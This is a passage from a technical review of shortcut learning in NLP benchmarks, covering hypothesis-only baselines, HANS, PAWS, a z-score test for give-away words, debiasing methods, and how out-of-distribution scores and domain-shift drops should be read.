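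The two scores do limit how much the hypothesis alone can explain. The hypothesis-only model got 38.4% of the examples wrong. Even if the full model got all the others right, it needed another 27.8 points to reach 89.4%, so it must have answered at least 72% of these correctly, which would be hard to do without using the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. That is plausible, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. For example, mislabelled examples probably end up in the hard group more often, and any good model would lose points on them.

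A better test keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They took 300 test examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise, in which the girl walked an ox through a green field, contradicted it. The new premise, in which an ox carried her through the Sahara, entailed it. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the original label with either premise.

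The full model gave the new label in about 73% of cases, compared with 16% for a word-counting model. So RoBERTa did use the premise, even though it had learned from data full of artefacts. When a neutral example became an entailment, however, it was correct only 42% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute some of its confident errors on a related task to strong artefacts. They call hypothesis-only baselines "agnostic warning signs", because a high score shows only that a model might be ignoring the premise.

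Román Jaimes's 2025 experiment supports this view. He selected SNLI examples with give-away phrases, had a language model rewrite each premise to change the label, and counted how often a model got both versions right. A model that ignored the premise would score zero, because it would give both versions the same label. Before any special training, his model got both right in 63.5% of the pairs. It may still have used shortcuts in many of the remaining pairs, and results may differ between datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) ran the same kind of test on more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input may still rely on only part of it, depending on the task and data. Researchers still use these baselines, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats the warning that a baseline's success shows that a cue exists,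 not that models use it.

A low score from a hypothesis-only model can also mislead, because a dataset can still contain simple patterns that are visible only when both sentences are present (*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, 2019). One such pattern is the number of words that the premise and hypothesis share.

### Word overlap in NLI: HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models had learned three rules based on word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. They built the HANS dataset to test for these rules, and included examples where each rule gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one.

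| Heuristic: the premise entails... | Rule is right | Rule is wrong | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 95% / 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken stretch of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." | 99% / 4% |
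| Constituent: any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." / "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." | 98% / 16% |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, but McCoy and colleagues wrote examples for the broader rules that don't fit the narrower ones. They wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination, so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses such as "The book read the student". They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

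BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, got 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it answered "entailment" almost every time, as the table shows. Its accuracy was 0% on pairs where swapping the subject and object changes the meaning. It did better on some other constructions. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly answered about half the time that "The doctor resigned" doesn't follow, but it always answered that "The lawyer danced" does.

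The difficulty of the sentences doesn't fully explain these errors. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 crowdworkers, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists, who averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both labels (75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments). If difficulty were the only cause, we would expect BERT's errors to be spread more evenly too. But its accuracy where the rules fail is 4% to 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This pattern is good evidence that BERT's behaviour followed the rules, though the exact scores vary between fine-tuning runs.

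BERT could tell a subject from an object, since earlier work had shown that the same pretrained model does well on grammatical tasks that require this distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's training data, about 8% of its size, BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% on every part of HANS. This could partly be memorisation of the templates. When they left some templates out of the added data, the results on those were mixed. On a separate set of short comparative sentences with complete word overlap, accuracy on non-entailments rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%. BERT could learn that word order matters for inference, but MNLI had too few examples that required it to.

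### Word overlap in paraphrase: PAWS

Zhang and colleagues built PAWS, the paraphrase counterpart of HANS, by swapping words within a sentence and using a language model to keep only natural-sounding results. Most swaps change the meaning, so they also paraphrased sentences from Wikipedia by translating them into German and back. Five people judged every pair, and the tests include only pairs on which at least four agreed.

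BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS pairs made from QQP questions. Of these pairs, 31.3% are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score almost the same. With 677 test pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points, which is larger than the difference between the two scores. After the researchers added 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's PAWS score rose to 85% and its performance on QQP did not drop. A simple word-counting model did not improve in the same way, because it does not represent word order.

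### A statistical test for give-away words

HANS and PAWS test for a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that searches a dataset for suspicious words automatically. They start from a strict assumption, that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry any information about the label. With three equally common labels, each label should then have a probability of 1/3 among the examples that contain a given word. The test measures how far the data depart from this:

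z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label in question, and p₀ is the expected share, 1/3 for SNLI. The denominator is the standard error, so z is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected one. The table gives z for invented counts.

| Word | Occurrences (n) | With the label | Share (p̂) | z |
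|---|---|---|---|---|
| "garden", in a dataset of 100,000 pairs | 900 | 360 neutral | 40% | 4.2 |
| "garden", in a dataset of 400,000 pairs | 3,600 | 1,440 neutral | 40% | 8.5 |
| "saxophone" | 18 | 12 contradictions | 67% | 3.0 |

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so if each were tested at the 1% level (z above 2.3), some 280 would pass by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 1% by 28,000, which raises the z threshold to about 5. Two thirds of the occurrences of "saxophone" are in contradictions, but the word falls below this threshold because it occurs only 18 times. "Garden" passes only in the larger dataset, although its share of neutral examples is the same in both.

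Collecting more data doesn't remove artefacts. In a simplified model with two labels, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who thinks of examples without bias but, when one contains a certain word and has the unexpected label, discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Among the examples containing the word, the share with the expected label is then 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, it is two thirds, however many examples the writer produces. More examples only shrink the standard error, so more words cross the threshold for statistical significance.

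On SNLI, the test picks out some obvious words, like "nobody". Román Jaimes gives counts for pairs of words, from which we calculate a z of about 60 for "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times and always in a contradiction. The test also picks out words that few people would suspect, such as "for" and "to", which have the highest scores for the neutral label, perhaps because workers added so many purposes. To see whether models pick up such preferences, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. For a model trained on the much smaller RTE, the difference was 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so this doesn't show how much the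 same words influence a model in full sentences.

### When a correlated word is not spurious

The assumption behind the test is open to dispute. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, and Gardner and colleagues would count this as an artefact. It would not be an artefact under the definition from Li and colleagues' survey in the first section, because the word is informative about real reviews too. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting reviews should use the word. They argue that a test of language understanding should not reward a model for relying on it, since "amazing" can also occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

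Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both more common in the positive reviews of a dataset. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers in another city may dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, and it is also more likely to fail out of distribution.

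Individual words are uninformative about the label only in very unusual datasets. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that reviewers call food "delicious" or "disgusting", negating the word 10% of the time whatever their opinion. Positive reviews then mostly contain "was delicious" and occasionally "wasn't disgusting", and 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. "Delicious" would be uninformative only if reviewers used a negation half the time. Eisenstein shows this with a small artificial grammar and concludes that a correlation between a word and a label is necessary for a spurious correlation but not sufficient. Someone who knows the task therefore has to decide which correlations are a threat.

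The word "not" is a difficult case because it is part of an artefact and also affects the meaning. In the earlier pair about the man who is awake, deleting "not" turns the entailment into a contradiction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the correct label depends on, are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones. A model that ignored "not" would be as wrong as one that always took it for a sign of contradiction. For the same reason, removing the correlation from the data can do harm. According to *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in a dataset, and too much removes meaningful information. The z-score is therefore best used to find candidates. It doesn't measure whether a candidate's link with the label would survive a change of dataset, which is what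 matters for OOD evaluation.

### Why shortcuts do well in distribution

A shortcut that improves accuracy on the training data also improves accuracy on an ID test. In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The other two rules are right about 95% of the time. A model that adopts these rules during training gets most of these examples right, and its few errors add little to the total loss.

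The errors lower the test score even less. The 261 contradicting examples are less than 0.1% of MNLI's 393,000 training examples, so an in-distribution test set of 10,000 would contain about seven. A model that got all seven wrong would lose 0.07 percentage points. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) count 727 such examples in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, presumably because they matched words differently, but even at that rate the model would lose less than 0.2 points. Half of HANS consists of examples like these, so the same weakness can lower a model's score on HANS by up to 50 points.

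In 133 of the 261 examples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

### The role of a few counterexamples

These rare examples matter a great deal for pretrained models. In 2020, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MNLI for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged the results over five runs. A BERT-sized network without pretraining got 49.9% on HANS. The smaller BERT model got 62.5%, up from 53.8% in earlier work with shorter training, and the larger RoBERTa model got 77.1%. These scores don't show that pretraining taught the models enough about language to handle a kind of example they had never met, because MNLI contains a few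 examples of that kind.

Tu and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the models had learned from the counterexamples in MNLI itself. They ranked the neutral and contradictory examples by how many of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, removed those with the most overlap and trained the models again. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and with 6.4% removed most pretrained models did no better than guessing. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pretraining therefore helped mainly by letting the models learn more from a small number of counterexamples.

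The effect is just as clear for paraphrase. In one experiment, BERT trained on QQP and several other datasets scored 45.9% on PAWS. Removing 228 non-paraphrases with complete word overlap from QQP's 364,000 pairs lowered PAWS accuracy to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on QQP was 91.3% in all three cases, so the ID score did not reflect either drop.

Tu and colleagues conclude that the models don't extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data. If they are right, a good score on HANS means that a model has learned a pattern that is rare in MNLI. Their results fit this. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples involve lexical overlap without a subsequence or constituent, and RoBERTa's advantage over BERT was largest on that part of HANS. The models also learned the rare examples more slowly. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about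 three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how complicated they are. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and the two in a pair often differ subtly. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, all the models quickly reached 100% accuracy. With the same number of PAWS examples, almost 12,000, the models had difficulty reaching 90%. QQP contains only about 250 examples of this kind, and none of the pretrained models trained on it alone scored above 43% on PAWS.

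## Does a good out-of-distribution score show that a model avoids shortcuts?

HANS and PAWS each test for a known shortcut, but a good score on an ordinary OOD dataset shows little about whether a model uses a shortcut that also works on that dataset. Suppose model A gets 80% of examples right whether or not a shortcut works, while model B gets 90% right where it works and 50% where it doesn't. If the shortcut works on 90% of the OOD examples, B scores 86%, which is higher than A's 80%. B scores lower than A only if the shortcut works on fewer than 75% of the examples.

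To find out how often this happens, researchers need a separate measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut. The most direct comparison of such a measure with OOD scores comes from question answering, where a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question.

### Measuring reliance by splitting the data

One known shortcut in question answering is to pick a phrase close to words from the question. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, measured reliance on it by computing, for each example in SQuAD's validation set, the distance between the correct answer and the nearest question word. They split the examples at a threshold and compared a model's accuracy on the two parts. To avoid counting random variation, they repeatedly drew 800 examples from each part and used only the gap between the two 95% intervals:

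reliance = max(0, low₁ − high₂, low₂ − high₁),

where low and high are the ends of each interval. If a model gets 90% on one part and 80% on the other, the intervals run from about 88% to 92% and from 77% to 83%, so the measured reliance is about 5 points instead of 10. The threshold is the one that gives the largest gap.

A gap can also arise because one part is harder for everyone. SQuAD's validation set has answers from three annotators, so Mikula and colleagues could measure the same gap for people. The human gap was considerable only for answer length, probably because it is harder to decide where a long answer begins and ends. A model can close the gap by getting worse on the easier part, so Mikula and colleagues always report accuracy on the harder part too.

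### Ranking question-answering models in two ways

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, used this measure to check OOD tests. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, five from the thirty most-downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face and five they trained themselves. They ranked the models by accuracy on SQuAD and on five OOD datasets, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

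They also ranked the models by reliance on five shortcuts, measured as the relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD examples that each shortcut doesn't solve. The shortcuts are to pick an answer near the question's words, the first entity of the right type (such as a person for a "who" question), an answer that shares rare keywords with the question, an answer that shares any words with the question, or an answer of a typical length. The average drop ranged from 3.6% for a large ELECTRA model to 7.2% for the smaller BERT.

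Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the number of pairs of models that both rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset | τ between accuracy ranking and average shortcut ranking | Pairs of models in the same / opposite order | Average reliance of a model trained on the dataset |
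|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 / 4 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 / 5 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 / 5 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 37 / 6 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 / 16 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 24 / 20 | 3.22% |

The pair counts exclude tied pairs and are calculated from the ranks that Štefánik and colleagues published. For TriviaQA, the paper prints 0.81 in a figure but 0.87 in a table. The ranks give 0.81, so the figure is correct.

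A high score on TriviaQA, AdversarialQA or NewsQA therefore tends to go with less reliance on these shortcuts. A high score on NaturalQuestions is almost no evidence of less reliance, and the ID score is a much better guide. The evidence that the best OOD sets are better guides than the ID score is weaker. Ranking the models by TriviaQA score puts four pairs in the wrong order, and ranking them by their ID score on SQuAD puts six, which is a small difference with only ten models.

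Even TriviaQA mostly tracks reliance on one shortcut. Its τ is 0.78 for closeness to the question's words, but between 0.29 and 0.42 for the other four. The rankings also disagree more about the best models than about the worst. Someone choosing a model by its score on either NewsQA or NaturalQuestions would pick a T5 model with an average reliance of 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model. That is 29% more, although the paper's text gives 23%. About three quarters of the difference comes from answer length, the only feature on which people also show a considerable gap, so some of the difference may not reflect a shortcut.

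### Do the datasets share their shortcuts?

Štefánik and colleagues partly blame shortcuts that the OOD datasets share with SQuAD. To test this, they trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and used SQuAD's validation set to measure how much each model relied on the shortcuts (last column of the table). These averages seem to cover seven shortcuts, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The model trained on NaturalQuestions relied on the shortcuts about as much as the one trained on SQuAD, and the models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much. Even the AdversarialQA model relied significantly on three of the seven, and the NewsQA model on four. If a model learns a shortcut from TriviaQA, the shortcut presumably helps it answer TriviaQA's questions.

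Other work supports this. Mikula and colleagues examined shortcuts that models learn from SQuAD and found that models also learned each one from at least one other dataset. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) compared how easily models learn three shortcuts. The position of the answer in the passage was the easiest to learn in both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, except for RoBERTa on SQuAD.

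The size of the effect is less certain. SQuAD is itself OOD for a model trained on TriviaQA, so the model may do badly on the harder examples because they are both hard and unfamiliar. Shortcuts therefore probably don't explain all of the 15%.

Shared shortcuts also don't explain why some test sets are much more informative than others. If they were the main reason, TriviaQA should be one of the worst tests, since training on it produces one of the most reliant models, but it is the best of the five. Training on NaturalQuestions produces a model no more reliant on shortcuts than training on SQuAD does, yet its ranking of models is almost unrelated to their shortcut reliance. Štefánik and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear relation and suggest that the format of the text matters, because SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions' contain references.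 Scores on these datasets might mostly reflect how well a model copes with such features. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by removing the markers.

### How far this applies to GLUE tasks

QNLI is the closest GLUE task, because Wang and colleagues made it from SQuAD. The model only has to predict whether a sentence contains the answer, so a preference for short answers no longer helps in the same way, but shared words and entities still could. For example, a sentence that names a person looks like an answer to a "who" question, whatever the sentence is about. GLUE-X tests QNLI models on NewsQA, one of the more informative datasets in the table. This is mildly encouraging, but the result may not hold when the task changes from marking answers to classifying sentences.

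The NLI datasets SNLI and MNLI probably share shortcuts, because crowdworkers wrote their hypotheses in much the same way. However, the exact correlations don't carry over. Štefánik and colleagues studied only question answering because they knew of just three documented shortcuts for NLI, too few for a comparable ranking.

Reliance on shortcuts may also differ for sentiment classification. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns that might predict the label, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and kept those with statistical support. A language model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If this lowered the fine-tuned model's probability for the label associated with the pattern, they concluded that the model had relied on it. On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On the sentiment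 task SST-2, they could test five patterns, and BERT relied on none of them.

The SST-2 result doesn't show that sentiment models are free of shortcuts. It comes from one training run, and the candidate patterns were mostly lists of words like "best" and "awful", which also indicate sentiment in real reviews. A word like "pizza", from Eisenstein's example, would be a better test.

### Does a better challenge-set score show that the shortcut is gone?

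Challenge sets avoid the problem of shared shortcuts, so researchers use HANS to judge debiasing methods, which try to make a model rely less on shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava applied several of these methods to BERT and MNLI, and two of them improved the HANS score in different ways.

Product of experts (PoE) changes the training. A simple bias model first learns to predict the label from the suspected patterns alone. The main model then trains together with it, and the combined prediction is

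softmax(log p_b + log p_m),

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities from the bias model and the main model. Suppose a pair has high word overlap, and the bias model gives entailment 80% and the other two labels 10% each. If the main model is undecided, the combined prediction is the same. When the correct label is entailment, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, so the main model has little left to learn. When it is contradiction, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that break the pattern, and researchers test it without the bias model.

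LEACE instead edits the vectors the network computes for its inputs. It finds the directions in which these vectors differ depending on whether a pattern is present and removes them with a projection, so a linear classifier can no longer detect the pattern.

| BERT on HANS | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | Entailment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
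| Ordinary training | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | about 99% | 52.41% |
| PoE | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | about 95% | 63.84% |
| LEACE | 50.2% | 35.8% | 34.3% | 72.2% | 57.34% |

The first two entailment figures follow from the overall scores if both halves of HANS count equally. Ravuru and Srivastava report entailment accuracy above 97% for every method except LEACE, but that doesn't quite fit PoE's overall score. The LEACE figures are also inconsistent by about a point, so small differences in this table mean little.

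PoE weakens the model's reliance on word overlap, most clearly in the lexical-overlap cases, but does not remove it. The overall score rises by 11 points, yet the model still answers "entailment" 85% of the time on non-entailments where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. A model that guessed without using the shortcut would be right much more often.

LEACE has a higher average on the non-entailments than PoE, but it also gets more than a quarter of the entailments wrong. Most of its gain could come from answering "entailment" less often, without being any better at judging which pairs are entailments. If we changed 27% of ordinary BERT's "entailment" answers at random, its accuracy on entailments would fall to about 72%, and its average on non-entailments would rise from 5% to about 31%, compared with 40% for LEACE. The same calculation for PoE gives a random gain of only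 4 points, against an actual gain of 27, so PoE did help the model distinguish entailments from non-entailments. LEACE also lowered BERT's score on MNLI itself by about 15 points, which suggests that the projection removed information the model needed for the task.

Even the PoE result depends on the baseline. Ordinary BERT scored 52.4% on HANS in *UNMASK*, but 62.85% in *Guide the Learner* (2023) and 62.4% in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025). The debiased model in *UNMASK* scored barely higher than the ordinary BERT models in the other two papers.

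Debiasing can also reduce accuracy where the correlation is useful. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) found that PoE lowered in-distribution accuracy in most experiments, and that all the methods it compared reduced accuracy on QQP, particularly on duplicates. This would make sense if the models had learned to rely less on word overlap, since real duplicates often share many words. Improvement on one challenge set also doesn't guarantee improvement on others. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) reported no strategy that made models more robust on every adversarial dataset it used.

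### What debiasing changes inside the model

A model can stop acting on a shortcut while still representing it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with a probe, a simple linear classifier whose only input is a model's internal vector for a sentence pair. The probe predicted whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They then divided the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers without the probe by the number needed with it. This ratio, called compression, is 1 if the probe is useless and higher if the information is easier to extract.

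Compression was 3.2 for BERT after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. It rose to 4.8 with the debiasing method that did best on lexical overlap, while accuracy on the corresponding non-entailments in HANS rose from 39% to 75%. The models that resisted the shortcut best tended to represent it more clearly, perhaps because a model may need to notice word overlap in order to discount it. The probe shows what information is available, but not whether the model uses it to choose a label.

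A model can score better on HANS without representing the shortcuts more clearly. When Korakakis and colleagues repeated the test in 2025, PoE again raised compression, from 2.9 to 3.9 for lexical overlap, and so did most other methods. Their own method, InterpoLL, lowered it slightly to 2.7 and had the highest HANS score, 75.6%. InterpoLL uses a small model to find training examples that go against the shortcuts, and mixes their internal vectors into those of ordinary examples with the same label.

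Direct measurements of reliance don't always change in line with test scores either. Ravuru and Srivastava used their rewritten examples to compare BERT before and after debiasing. Retraining only the classifier head on balanced data reduced reliance by 62%, but the model became no more robust on NLI. PoE reduced reliance by 52% on average, with large differences between runs, but improved the HANS score far more.

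Mikula and colleagues found an even sharper mismatch between OOD scores and shortcut reliance in question answering. Confidence regularisation trains a model to be less confident on examples that a shortcut solves. When they used it against the shortcut of choosing answers near the question's words in the passage, average F1 on three OOD datasets rose by 2.8 points, but reliance on that shortcut also rose by 1.1 points. LearnedMixin, a variant of PoE, reduced reliance the most on average, yet it lowered OOD F1 by 5.3 points. A researcher who saw only the OOD scores would have concluded that the first method removed the shortcut and the second increased reliance on shortcuts.

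### Why OOD tests are still useful

These conflicts are most common when researchers compare debiasing methods. Among ordinary models with different pretraining, Mikula and colleagues found that those with better OOD scores mostly relied less on shortcuts. T5 was the exception, with the best OOD scores but not the lowest reliance. An OOD test is therefore reasonable evidence for choosing between ordinary models, if the test set is one of the informative ones.

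OOD tests can also reveal problems nobody has thought of. Splitting the data requires someone to suspect a particular shortcut first, and the method in *UNMASK* finds only patterns that can be written as a short piece of code, which excludes most preferences for a topic or style. Štefánik and colleagues acknowledge that the known shortcuts are only a small subset of possible failures. NaturalQuestions can still be a useful test despite its low correlation. If references in the text cause some models to make errors, anyone who plans to use those models on similar text would want to know.

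Ordinary OOD sets also show how far a gain on a challenge set extends to other data. In a comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, Minimax raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4% to 72.4%, but raised its average on six GLUE-X tasks only from 69.3 to 69.9. InterpoLL raised that average to 72.4. Both methods make a model much better at the kind of example HANS contains, but a researcher needs the GLUE-X results to see that only InterpoLL helped much on other data.

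An average over a whole OOD set can still hide the examples on which a shortcut fails, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. If the shortcut is known, researchers can check for this by splitting the OOD set as Mikula and colleagues split SQuAD. In the example at the start of this section, model B's 86% would separate into 90% on one part and 50% on the other.

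## Is a drop in accuracy a failure to generalise or a harder test set?

A model can score lower on new data because the new examples are harder. Contracts are more difficult to read than photo captions, for people as well as models. When T5's accuracy falls from about 91% on Amazon reviews to 50% on tweets, the drop alone doesn't show how much is due to the change of domain and how much to the difficulty of the tweets. To separate the two, researchers need another score on the new data for comparison, such as that of people or of a model trained on that domain.

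### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use a model trained on the new data as the reference. They start from one pretrained model and compare three scores:

- SS, the score after training and testing on the source domain;
- ST, the score after training on the source domain and testing on the target domain;
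- TT, the score after training and testing on the target domain.

From these they calculate two drops:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST.

Most papers report only the source drop. The two are related by a simple identity:

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT).

The last term compares how well a model does on each domain after training on that domain. Calderon and colleagues treat it as the difference in difficulty between the domains.

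In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on B, while a model trained on B scores 80 on B. The source drop is 15 points, but 10 of these arise because B is harder than A. The target drop is 5 points. A model trained and tested on a third domain, C, scores 70, so C is harder still. The table adds invented ST scores for other pairs of these domains to show all four combinations of signs for the two drops.

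| Source to target | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 72 | 70 | 18 | −2 |
| C to B | 70 | 75 | 80 | −5 | 5 |
| B to A | 80 | 91 | 90 | −11 | −1 |

From A to B, both drops are positive, so the model loses accuracy and does worse than a model trained on B. From A to C, the source drop is the largest in the table, yet the model beats the one trained on C. This could happen if A's training examples are more varied or have more reliable labels. The shift from C to B is the easiest to misread, because the model's score rises by 5 points even though a model trained on B would score another 5 points higher. The score rises because B is an easy domain. From B to A, the model gains accuracy and does slightly better than the one trained on A, so there is no sign of a problem.

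Someone who already has a model and wants to know how far its accuracy will fall below the published figure needs the source drop. The target drop estimates how much labelled data from the new domain would help, so it is the one to use when deciding whether to pay for that data.

### How much of the source drop is difficulty?

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for seven tasks, 21 models and more than 14,000 domain shifts. Some of the models were fine-tuned, and others received only a few examples in the prompt. The domains within a task share a collection procedure and annotation guidelines, and the researchers used balanced labels and training sets of equal size. With unequal training sets, the target drop would partly measure the amount of training data. For the shift from MRPC to QQP, for example, it would compare a model trained on 3,700 pairs with one trained on 364,000.

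For NLI, the domains were genres of MNLI. Large fine-tuned models lost only about 1.5 points on average when tested on a different genre from the one they were trained on. Differences in difficulty can't explain this average if each genre serves equally often as source and as target. SS − TT for a move from fiction to travel guides is the negative of SS − TT for the move back, so these differences cancel and the average source drop equals the average target drop.

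For individual shifts, difficulty matters much more. Among fine-tuned NLI models, SS − TT explained 83% of the variance in the source drop but only 6% in the target drop. If a model loses much more accuracy on one genre than on another, the most likely reason is that the first genre is harder even for models trained on it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a move to a harder domain can often explain a large source drop.

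The 83% is partly a result of arithmetic. SS − TT is one of the two components of the source drop, so the percentage will be high whenever the other component, the target drop, varies little from shift to shift. We can calculate from the two percentages that the standard deviation of the target drop was about half that of the difference in difficulty. So genres differed more in difficulty than in how well models transferred to them.

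A high percentage also doesn't mean that the target drop is zero, as Calderon and colleagues point out. Suppose that after every shift, a model scores exactly 5 points lower than a model trained on the target. The target drop is then always 5 points, and because it doesn't vary, SS − TT explains 100% of the variance in the source drop.

### When the target-trained model is a poor reference

The small drop between MNLI genres may make the models seem to generalise better than they do. The same writing habits appear across the genres, so a shortcut learned from one probably works in the others. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier lost 1.6 points between MNLI's matched and mismatched sections, about as little as the large models that were given both sentences. The comparisons involve different pairs of genres, but a drop of this size is compatible with heavy use of shortcuts.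 The target drop doesn't correct for this, because a shortcut used by both models raises TT and ST by similar amounts and cancels out in the difference.

Artefacts that exist only in the target data have the opposite effect. Two equally good NLI models might both score 80% on a dataset without give-away words. If the target data contain such words, the model trained on those data can learn them and might score 86%. The target drop would then be 6 points, although the other model is no worse at NLI. This may happen with SNLI. Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa model scored 91% after training on SNLI, while the T5 model that Yuan and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 87.32% on SNLI. If the two models are otherwise comparable, the target drop is about 4 points, but some of that may be because the RoBERTa model could learn SNLI's give-away words during training.

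For the same reason, SS − TT doesn't measure only difficulty. A dataset with strong artefacts looks easy whenever the model is trained on it. SNLI may look easier than MNLI partly because its labels are easier to guess from the hypothesis alone.

Models that Tu and colleagues trained directly on HANS examples quickly reached 100%, whereas BERT models trained on MNLI have scored between about 52% and 63% in the studies already described. With the HANS-trained models as the reference, the target drop is around 40 points or more, so the sentences are not simply too hard for BERT. However, the HANS-trained models may just have learned the dataset's templates. HANS would look much harder if the reference were the crowdworkers' average of 76%.

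Often there is no target-trained model to compare with. Few contrast sets or challenge sets come with training data of a similar size to the source dataset, and even MNLI's mismatched genres have no official training set. According to Calderon and colleagues, robustness research has concentrated on challenge sets, and this lack of training data may be one reason it has relied on the source drop.

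### People as the reference

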